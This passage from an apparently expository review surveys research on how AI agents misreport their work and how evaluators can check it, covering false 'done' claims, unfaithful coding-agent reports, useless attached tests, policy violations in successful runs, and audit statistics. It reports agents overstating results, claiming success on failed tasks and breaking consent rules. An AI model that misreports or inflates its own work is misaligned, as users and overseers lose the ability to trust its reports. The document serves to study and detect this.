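Requiring subagents made agents read more and find more defects. Coverage therefore does better on the intervention test than step counts or test files did, although subagents may also help in other ways. The last two rows move in opposite directions because far fewer runs were incomplete. A user who assigns 600 reviews would receive 93 fewer misleading reports with subagents, but would have even less reason to trust an incomplete review.

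The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% could have happened without delegation making agents less honest. Runs with subagents touched 97% of the files on average, so the remaining gaps were probably smaller and easier to overlook, and the main agent may have had no information about what its subagents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

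Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to correct this by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet 205 of the 219 incomplete runs (93.6%) by the later GPT-5.6 models still ended in misleading reports. The experiment can't show what caused the misleading reports.

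These rates may not be typical of file reviews. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

### Work reports in real coding projects

A study of ordinary work found a lower figure, though it measured something slightly different. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled one report per session from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They checked each report's claims against the preceding conversation and tool records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support, and 57 contained three or more.

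The share is calculated from all reports, whether or not the work succeeded, and a long report has more chances to contain a false claim. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left claims unresolved when evidence was missing. The sample comes only from developers who chose to log their sessions in public projects.

Yang and colleagues classified the errors in 339 other claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In 13% it misdescribed an action or a check, in 12% it gave a faulty technical explanation, and in 8% it attributed real evidence to the wrong file or version. Some claims could fall into more than one category. The set excludes errors that users never noticed, so the mix of errors across all reports may differ.

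Many of the false claims came with real evidence of work. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the old version, which was still running. Someone skimming either log would have found passing checks.

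Sorting out such a claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time.

### Claims that the task succeeded

Advani studied claims about results in 9,876 published runs by eight models on tau2-bench. In 1,730 of them, the final state of the environment was wrong. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the closing message. A failure counted as a false success if the message had a phrase such as "has been processed" and no phrase such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A person who checked 200 of the clear cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

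False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, but only 3% in telecom (15 of 442). The simulated telecom customer has tools too and can notice that the phone still doesn't work, which may stop an agent from claiming success. But only one domain has such a customer, so some other difference could explain the gap. False successes also ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

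On AppWorld, agents record a status of "success" or "fail" when they finish, so Advani didn't need to interpret any wording. Two of the four agent designs never recorded "fail", so Advani excluded them, along with runs that recorded no status. Of the 1,879 remaining failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) had recorded "success". The models were old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so this figure is weak evidence about current agents.

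*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for agents that control a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. Each agent attempted 25 tasks three times and could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded. A hidden program checked the physical outcome. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 37 or 34, depending on the software around it.

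All of these rates are shares of failures. A user who reads "done" needs to know what share of such claims are false, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

| Setting | False claims, share of failures | Share of success claims | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 45% of 393 | at least 11% | 10% |
| Retail service | 47% of 895 | at least 12% | 11% |
| Telecom service | 3% of 442 | at least 0.4% | 0.4% |
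| AppWorld, two agent designs | 76% of 1,879 | 71% of 2,014 | 41% |
| Robot, GPT-6 Astra | 15% of 20 | 5% of 57 | 4% |
| Robot, Claude Opus 5, shared framework | 34% of 38 | 27% of 49 | 17% |
| Robot, Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% of 41 | 27% of 41 | 15% |

The customer-service figures in the third column are minimums because they assume that every successful run ended with a claim of success. Airline agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures, but most runs succeeded, so perhaps one claim of success in nine was false. In AppWorld, the share of failures with false claims was less than twice as high, yet most claims of success were false.

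The robot figures also depend on how one counts attempts that hit a limit before the agent could give a verdict. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code hit a limit first in 18 of its 41 failures. It gave a verdict in the other 23 and claimed success in 11 of them, or 48%.

Browser agents also signal completion, using an action that ends the run. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) altered websites in ways that a competent user could work around, then checked each site's stored data after the run. One common alteration returned a forged success message when the site had saved nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro received such a message when it tried to return an item on a shopping site, and it ended the run without looking at the order again.

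Six agents that read web pages as text each attempted 519 altered tasks. Of the runs they declared finished, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent. Not all of these failures were false claims of success, since an agent can end a run after admitting failure. The rates apply only to the altered sites. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72.1% of the tasks on the ordinary sites and 44.5% on the altered ones.

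Whether an agent declared a run finished carried almost no information for four of the six agents, because they declared at least 99% of their runs finished. Claude Opus 4.7 declared only about 65% finished, and 55% of those had failed, so its declarations were a poor sign of success. Yin and colleagues conclude that it was no more accurate than the others when it declared a run finished. But it failed 68.4% of all its altered tasks, which implies that more than 90% of the runs it didn't declare finished had failed, so the lack of a declaration was a good sign of failure.

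For some other agents, a missing report is weaker evidence of failure. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) tested models on 1,000 short tasks in simulated homes, such as finding and switching on a lamp. The models saw only camera images and had to end with a report. InternVL3.5-38B ran out of steps without reporting in 66.1% of episodes, but it had already completed the task in about 30% of those. Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed almost the same share of tasks as InternVL (40.4%, against 39.9%) but ended with a correct report in 37.1% of episodes, against InternVL's 17.4%.

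Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, falsely reported success in 69.9% of episodes. Across the ten models analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, so misjudging a nearly finished task does not explain them. The agents may have misread the scene or reported success as a way to stop.

### Detecting false claims of success

Having another model read the log helps less than one might expect. Advani gave about 300 customer-service runs to five LLM judges under five sets of instructions, including a checklist and a version that left out the agent's closing message. Some judges also received the benchmark's description of what the agent should have done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the best AUROC, the 0.64 mentioned earlier, when it didn't see the closing message. It scored 0.58 with the full run and 0.63 with the description of the correct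 actions.

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. In a random pair of one false success and one honest failure, the judges rated the honest failure as less complete at least 70% of the time, although both had failed. The rewriting experiment described earlier also supports this explanation, since a confident closing message changed about a quarter of the verdicts.

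Closing language can't be the whole explanation, because the judges favoured false successes about as strongly when they saw no closing message, and even when they saw only the user's requests and the tool calls with their results. An agent that gives up and transfers the customer to a human probably also leaves a less complete-looking series of tool calls. Advani makes a similar point about AppWorld, where the judges saw only tool calls and seemed to credit long, complex sequences, but didn't test this by varying the sequences' length.

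Advani's simple classifier did better on the customer-service runs. It counts words and pairs of words, gives less weight to those that appear in most runs, and learns from checked results which ones go with false success. The version that Advani compared with the judges reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unseen tasks. Phrases such as "has been" and "successfully" were among its most useful features. These phrases seem to reassure the judges, but according to Advani, the classifier learned to treat them as signs of false success.

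The way Advani labelled the runs may have helped the classifier. A failed run had to contain a phrase of this kind to count as a false success, while a successful run could end in any way, so the phrases would be more common among false successes by definition. Advani tested for this by removing the 30 most useful features, which hardly changed the result, and by training on everything except the closing message, which lowered the AUROC only from 0.934 to 0.924. These results suggest that the labelling had little effect, but they don't settle the question because both tests included tasks that also appeared in the training data.

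The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld has the same limitation as the judges' 0.54 there. All the runs had failed, so the classifier was predicting what an agent would say about a failure, which does not help determine whether a claim of success is true.

Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If people review the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the classifier catches 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. But these numbers can't come from equally mixed sets of runs. The share of false successes in a set follows from

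share = fraction reviewed × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of reviewed runs that are false successes, and recall is the share of all false successes that the review catches. With the published precision of 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, the classifier's set contained about 7% false successes and the judge's about 45%. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of them can't catch more than 22%, even with a perfect judge. The AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.64 are a fairer comparison, because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

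Surface features can therefore carry information about success, but people and LLM judges may mistake a sign of failure for a sign of success, or the reverse. Checked results are needed to tell which it is, and the answer can change with the task. On AppWorld's easiest tasks, false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures 37. On the hardest tasks, false successes averaged 51 and honest failures 34. A rule that treated short runs as suspicious would help identify false successes on the easiest tasks but would be misleading on the hardest.

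The direction also has to be relearned for each business, since the classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it was moved between the airline and retail domains. Adding labelled examples from the new domain improved the simplest version of the classifier but made a more complex one worse. Training on runs from 2024 and testing on newer ones gave an AUROC of 0.73, so a team would have to keep collecting checked results as its agents change.

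Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the earlier tool records. It lists the report's checkable claims, looks for evidence for each one and applies the error types from their classification. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

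The detector did far better than Advani's judges, but its task was easier because the people who labelled the claims used the same records as the detector and left out any claim the records couldn't settle. Advani's labels came from the final state of the database, which the judges couldn't see. If a website returns a forged success message, as in the browser experiments, a report that repeats the message matches the record but is still false.

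## Deployed coding agents and the weak points of the outcome check

Outside benchmarks, people usually decide whether to accept an agent's work. In public software projects, a coding agent submits a pull request (a proposed change with a description), and a maintainer merges it or closes it without merging. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which six agents, including Codex, Copilot and Devin, tried to fix a performance problem. By October 2025, 1,105 had closed, and 57% of those were merged.

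Performance fixes are hard to judge with ordinary tests, which pass with or without the fix because slow code can still give the right answers. A maintainer has to measure the code's performance to find out whether it improved.

### Attached tests and merges

The agents changed a test file in 37% of the 1,259 fixes for which Qi and colleagues had file data, but only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark. The merge rate was 51% for fixes with a performance test or benchmark, 54% for those with only functional tests, 60% for those that only adapted existing tests to the new code, and 58% for those with no test changes. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and there was no detectable association between the type of test change and merging within individual agents either.

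To find out whether merged fixes worked, the researchers rebuilt the code from before and after 30 of them. They ran the same operation on both versions 12 times at each of three workload sizes. They counted a fix as successful if the new code clearly beat the old by at least 5% at the largest size and the result was consistent with any figure the agent had promised. Eighteen fixes succeeded, three improved the code by less than the agent claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made it worse.

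The rate of nine in 30 may be too high for merged fixes in general, because Qi and colleagues chose fixes that they could run without a network or database. This favours small changes whose gains easily vanish.

The attached tests would rarely have revealed the problem. They ran on the old code for 28 of the 30 fixes, and for 17 of those they also passed on the old code. Even a test with a time limit can be useless. In a pull request to the rsbuild project, Copilot added a test that allows 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code about 41 microseconds. The test would fail only if the operation became more than 2,000 times slower.

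An attached test is therefore a stand-in. The list of changed files shows that it exists, but someone has to run it on the old code to learn whether it can detect the problem. A merge is also a stand-in, because it shows only that somebody accepted the fix, often the same person who had asked the agent for it. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through their users' accounts, and those users merged 306 of the fixes themselves, 209 of them within an hour. Of those 209, 97% have no human comment.

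The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio project, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to store frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. But the new code checks for saved data without ever saving any, so it recomputes the data every time.

Whether a fix was merged was more closely associated with the project's history with agents than with any measured property of the fix. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. Some projects may receive better fixes, but in one case the same change was rejected from one contributor and accepted from another. Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the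 same two lines, got another contributor's approval and merged the change within 14 minutes.

Description length is a misleading sign of success here too. Within Codex, Copilot and Devin separately, it had no detectable relation to merging. Rejected fixes had longer descriptions overall, with a median of 271 words against 97 for merged ones, but the agents differ in both length and merge rate. Codex writes about 40 words and had a merge rate of 73%, while Copilot writes almost 400 and had a rate of 50%.

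Qi and colleagues also reran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement, and only 6 achieved at least half of the claimed gain. This doesn't show that maintainers can tell which fixes work, because the rejected fixes got fewer runs than the merged ones, mostly on workloads an AI agent had built, and had to meet a different standard.

### Patches that pass the tests but not a maintainer's review

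Hidden tests don't depend on one person's decision, but a project's maintainers may still reject code that passes them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches as they normally would. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

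The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. To allow for this noise, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The reasoning works if maintainers accept a good patch 68% of the time and never accept a bad one. Then a model whose patches are good with probability q has an acceptance rate of

a = 0.68q, so q = a/0.68,

and an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. If maintainers sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted figure is too high.

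Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the pass rates on the hidden tests, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the hidden tests had missed a real error. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests aren't designed to measure. The second kind of rejection matters to a team that has to maintain the code, though a team that only wants to know whether a bug is gone can ignore it.

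METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap could be quite different for current models.

Tests can also reject good work. As OpenAI points out, developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so these tests can be too strict for other valid solutions. METR found little of this in its three projects. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only 1 of the 27 issues involved.

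### Successes that broke the rules

A check of the final result also misses how the agent got there. A customer-service agent can leave the right booking in the database after telling the customer about a rule that doesn't exist. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had three models attempt the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-Bench, four times each. GPT-5 then read every run, along with the company's policy and information about the correct solution.

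The judge checked whether the agent's actions followed policy, whether it described the policy and the data correctly, and whether its claims about its actions matched its tool calls. It also checked whether the agent respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. With U = 1 for a run that the benchmark scored as a success and each I equal to 1 if the agent met that requirement, the stricter score is

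U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆.

One violation therefore turns a success into a failure.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success without a violation | Successes with a violation | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 7.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 6.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 8.7 |
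| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 7.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 7.6 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. In retail, the stricter score also reversed the ranking of Mistral and Kimi. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They didn't check the unflagged successes in the same way, so the judge may have missed violations, and GPT-5 may have been lenient with its own runs.

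*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had a perfect score on τ²-Bench. This isn't a rate of serious harm, because a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden refund. In one kind of violation, the agent did arithmetic in its message instead of using the required calculator tool. For example, it added $248 and $259 and correctly got $507, so skipping the calculator did no harm there, though it is a bad habit.

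The rules in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, are harder to dismiss. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those (28%). Across all runs, 82% of permission incidents concerned consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but it broke a rule in 36% of those, so only about 52% of its runs reached them without a violation. The share of completed runs with a violation rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest.

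### Reading runs instead of counting steps

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators need to read the log of a run as well as check its result. An agent can pass a coding test by finding the fix in the project's later version history, so its score overstates its ability to repair code. An agent can also fail because the test environment lacks a Python package. Evaluators can't detect either problem from the pass or fail result alone.

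As a demonstration, they examined the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench with runs from 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had two language models read the runs, and then checked each task by hand. Half of the tasks were flawed. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

On average, the models passed 20.8% of the 50 tasks on all five attempts, and 40.0% of the 25 sound ones. This implies only 1.6% on the flawed tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails will raise scores whatever the reason for the failures, so the finding depends on the manual checks. An Amazon team that had reviewed the same tasks agreed with those checks on 41 of the 50.

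The conflicts with policy also complicate the results from Cao and colleagues. If an answer key requires a forbidden cancellation, an agent has to break the rules to succeed, so a few of the violations may result from errors in the benchmark.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, which is their reply to the objection that all this reading is unnecessary because only results matter and an unexpected shortcut is still a success. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally reliable on the sound tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade. The overall score doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a company with persistent customers.

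Another objection is that reading thousands of runs requires LLM judges, which make mistakes. In the demonstration, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as flawed and was right about 23, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 and was right about 24. Without the manual check, the researchers would have thrown out 12 sound tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, or 9 with Claude. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one defined behaviour is easier than doing the task, and that people can check a sample of the judge's labels. That seems right, but it makes the human check a required part of the method.

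None of this supports counting steps. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to write down exactly which behaviour they are looking for, validate the labels, and only then compare them with results. They suggest starting with how common the behaviour is among successes and failures, followed by the risk ratio:

RR = P(success | behaviour) / P(success | no behaviour).

They advise against causal claims without an experiment, even when the ratio is large. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) similarly starts with the purpose of the analysis and uses logs from 40 cybersecurity challenges to check that the evaluation itself worked.

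The number of tool calls also doesn't show whether an agent followed the rules. In the retail runs from Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 and Mistral made almost the same number of tool calls, but Mistral's successes were nearly three times as likely to involve a violation.

### Ranking employees by the tokens they use

In 2026, employees at Meta and Amazon built leaderboards that ranked their colleagues by AI use. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta's leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees and counted over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some employees kept agents working for hours to raise their totals. The creator of Meta's leaderboard took it down two days after a news report about it, and Meta says it did not request the removal.

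Amazon employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb their leaderboard. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon had told them token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. Amazon closed the leaderboard on May 29 and told Fortune (2026) that only some employees had used it, in a trial version. Its announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Employees told 404 Media they suspected that Amazon had really closed it because of cheating and wasted money, and one admitted cheating after managers complained that they used AI too little.

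Token use fails the manipulation test, since anyone can raise it without doing useful work. It may still be associated with productivity. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive. But the experience of one engineer who was already the best is poor evidence that others would improve by spending more. In a survey reported by LeadDev, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, and 57% called the measure ineffective at gauging real value.

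Token counts and similar measures could affect people's jobs as well as leaderboard rankings. Twenty-six Meta employees allege in a lawsuit that the company used data including token-use dashboards to choose people for layoffs, Fortune (2026) reports. Meta says the claims have no merit. A court refused to temporarily block the layoffs but left room for a later injunction, according to the law firm Manatt's note on the case, *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

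### What a sound outcome check needs

An outcome check should fail before the work is done and pass afterwards, and its threshold should be close to the result the user needs. In one fix that Qi and colleagues studied, Devin reported cutting the time for a calculation in Cal.com's scheduling software from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and added a test with a 2-second limit. That test would catch a return to the old code but miss a later change that made the new code 20 times slower.

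The check also has to run under realistic conditions. One merged fix to a Java library ran 9% slower than the old code on the four entries in its own test, but 4.8 times faster on 600. Whether it counts as a success depends on how many entries users have, so whoever writes the check has to find that out.

Side effects need their own checks. Fourteen of the 30 merged fixes that Qi and colleagues reran changed the program's behaviour in ways the description didn't mention. One was a fix to a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. After the fix, the limiter let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active. The researchers found such changes by generating new tests for the changed lines and comparing the outputs of the old and new code.

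Evaluators should test the outcome check on several correct solutions and on an agent that does nothing. Cao and colleagues found tasks whose answer keys left out legitimate solutions. They also found accidental successes, where the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out.

Where rules matter, evaluators have to decide which violations cancel a success before they see the results. Cao and colleagues suggest that future work weight violations by risk, which would distinguish skipping a calculator from making an unauthorised payment. If the final check is a person's judgement, that person should also review some work of known quality, as METR's maintainers did. Without the 47 human patches, METR would have blamed the models for rejections that partly reflected how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were.

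## Checking results directly and auditing a sample

Some outcome checks take very little effort. For example, a short program can find out whether an agent has copied a file to another server by checking how many bytes of the file that server holds. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) compared such a check with several stand-ins in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*. They asked seven models, eight times each, to copy a file to a named site in a storage service that spreads data over several sites, and to confirm that it had arrived. A separate program checked the service every three seconds. An attempt counted as a success if the program found the full number of bytes at the target within 30 seconds, which happened in 33 of the 56 trials.

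| Rule for accepting the task as done | Failures accepted (of 23) | Successes not accepted (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports completion | 21 | 9 |
| No failed calls or service alarms | 14 | 1 |
| An LLM judge approves the log | 0 | 20 |
| The target holds the file when the agent reports | 1 | 0 |

Accepting the agents' reports would have produced 21 false completions in 56 trials, while checking the target once would have produced only one. Reports of completion did not indicate success in these trials. Only 24 of the 45 attempts that reported completion had succeeded, compared with 9 of the 11 that did not report it. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted none of the failures but only 13 of the 33 successes.

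The comparison makes the state check look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used the same condition to define success. A file of the right size with the wrong contents would have passed the check and counted as a success. Four or five of the 21 false reports (the paper gives both figures) were about copies that arrived after the deadline, which might not matter to a user in no hurry.

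A single check did much worse when the task was to delete a file from every site. Agents failed in 16 of 56 trials. The check at report time accepted 9 of those failures as successes, and the agents themselves reported success in 12. One passing observation before the deadline was enough for success, so these nine checks probably came too late or covered only part of the condition. When a service takes time to carry out a request, evaluators have to decide in advance when to check and what the check should cover.

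### One relevant check and many calls

An agent can also check its own work by reading back what it has written. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested this with services that changed without notice between two similar tasks. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". If an agent still wrote "attendees", the service replied that it had accepted the request but stored an event with no participants.

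Many agents began by repeating the outdated request that had worked before. Of these runs, 183 of 184 failed when the agent didn't read back the result, while 94 of 97 succeeded when it did. The models differed a lot in how often they read back results, so the comparison partly reflects differences between models. But an agent that sent the outdated request and never looked at the result had almost no way to discover the mistake.

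An experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they told agents to read back the stored state before reporting and to correct any mismatch, success rose from 46% to 91%. Read-back therefore passes the intervention test in this setting. However, it also raised the average number of model calls from 4.0 to 6.5, so the extra calls could explain the improvement.

Another of their experiments suggests otherwise. In this one, the documentation left out what some numbers meant, such as whether priority 1 or 4 was the highest. Telling agents to read the documentation first made all of them do an extra search, but the success rate was 25%, compared with 23% without the instruction. Telling them to read back the result raised the success rate to 69%.

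The documentation search returned the same text whether the agent was about to succeed or fail. A read-back, by contrast, could show "Low" when the user had asked for the highest priority. The evidence in a result r depends on the ratio

P(r | success) / P(r | failure).

If a tool call's result is equally likely whether the task succeeded or failed, it provides no evidence about success, and repeating the call doesn't help. A single call whose result depends on the outcome can therefore provide more evidence than fifty such calls.

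Counting read-backs as evidence of success would still be a mistake. In the file-copying trials, 20 of the 21 false reports came after at least one read-back. In six cases the agent saw nothing at the target but still reported success. In five it took the successful submission of a transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and in four it read the whole folder's size instead of the file's. In a further test by Xu and colleagues, the service returned the stored object after every write. Success rose from 45% to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures the agent received an object that showed the error and did not write again.

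A program that compares the result with the request avoids these mistakes. Orzechowski and colleagues repeated the copying task and withheld each completion report until their program had confirmed the copy. If the check failed, the system waited or sent the agent back with the exact target. All 56 trials ended in a confirmed copy, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. Model costs rose by 5% to 17% for the two models with billing records, including in trials where the researchers slowed the transfer.

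### Estimating the success rate from an audit

Many tasks have no stored value that a program can check. An expert may have to read a whole conversation to find out whether an agent gave a customer good advice. A team can still estimate the agent's success rate by having experts check a random sample of runs. A signal that is easy to collect from all the other runs might make that estimate more precise.

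Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use such a signal without trusting it. Let Y be 1 for a verified success and 0 for a failure, and let f be the signal, such as 1 if the agent claims success and 0 if it doesn't. With N unaudited runs and n audited ones, the estimate is

average of f over the N unaudited runs + average of (Y − f) over the n audited runs.

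The second average measures how far the signal is off and corrects for it. The estimate has variance

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

Since N is usually large, the precision depends mostly on how closely the signal follows the outcome from run to run.

Suppose a company has 2,000 unaudited runs and 200 audited ones, and its agents claim success in 90% of each group. Auditors find 120 successes, 116 among the 180 runs where the agent claimed success and 4 among the other 20. Y − f is −1 for the 64 false claims, +1 for the 4 unclaimed successes and 0 for the rest. Its average is (4 − 64)/200 = −0.30, so the estimated success rate is 90% − 30% = 60%.

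The variance of Y − f is 68/200 − 0.30² = 0.25, and the variance of f is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is √(0.25/200 + 0.09/2,000), or 3.6 percentage points. The audit alone also gives 60%, with a standard error of √(0.24/200), or 3.5 points, so the 2,000 extra claims did not make the estimate more precise.

Suppose the company has a state check that wrongly passes 5 of the audited runs, wrongly fails 5 others, and passes 60% of the unaudited runs. The variance of Y − f falls to 10/200 = 0.05, and the standard error falls to √(0.05/200 + 0.24/2,000), or 1.9 points. Without the check, experts would have to audit about 650 runs to reach that precision.

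Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ so that a poor signal can't do much harm:

average of Y in the audit + λ × (average of f in the unaudited runs − average of f in the audit).

A weight of 0 ignores the signal and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is Cov(Y, f)/[(1 + n/N) · Var(f)], which a team can estimate from its data. In the example, the best weight is 0.40 for the agents' claims, which lowers the standard error to 3.3 points, and 0.81 for the state check, which lowers it to 1.8 points. Even with the best weight, the 2,000 claims improve precision only about as much as auditing 14 more runs would.

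A stand-in's value can be measured by the share of human labels it saves. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that with many unlabelled examples, this share is about r², the square of the stand-in's correlation with the outcome. The paper derives this for comparisons between translation systems, but the same algebra applies to a success rate. In the example, r² is 0.07 for the claims and 0.80 for the state check. In the file-copying trials, it is 0.05 for the agents' reports and 0.93 for checking the target, though the shared definition of success raises the second figure.

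Because r² ignores the sign of the correlation, a feature that predicts failure can save as much work as one that predicts success. Long runs or confident closing phrases could therefore be useful even where they predict failure. The audit shows the direction of the correlation, and λ is negative when the correlation is negative.

### What an audit requires

The method depends on choosing the audited runs at random. If experts in the example checked only runs with a claim of success, they would find 116 successes in 180, so the audit alone would give a success rate of 64% instead of 60%. Prediction-powered inference would give an estimate that is too low, 90% − 36% = 54%, because the average of Y − f in those runs is −64/180, or −36%. A team can audit some kinds of run more often than others, provided it sets the probability of auditing each kind in advance and weights each audited run by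 one divided by that probability.

The audited and unaudited runs must also come from the same population, so an audit from March may not correct the claims of an agent updated in April. The experts' check has to be sound too, since the method treats their verdicts as the truth and would carry over any of the faults in outcome checks described earlier.

The signal must not depend on the audited outcomes. A team could use a trained detector like Advani's as the signal, but a detector trained on the same 200 audited runs would look more accurate than it is. The usual solution is to divide the audited runs into parts and score each part with a detector trained on the others.

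Teams often check an audit's results as they come in and stop when the result looks clear, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 audits and recomputed a 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%.

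Related tasks cause a similar problem when a team compares agents. In another simulation, eight equally good agents attempted ten tasks from each of 40 code repositories. Treating all the tasks as independent produced a false difference between agents 18.8% of the time. The rate fell to 3.5% when the analysis accounted for how tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together.

### Correcting an LLM judge's scores

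The signal can also be an LLM judge's verdict, and much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about correcting judges' scores. Prediction-powered inference is one approach. The main alternative comes from medical testing and uses two error rates. A judge's sensitivity q₁ is the share of successes that it passes, and its specificity q₀ is the share of failures that it rejects. If the judge passes a share p of all runs, the corrected success rate is

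(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

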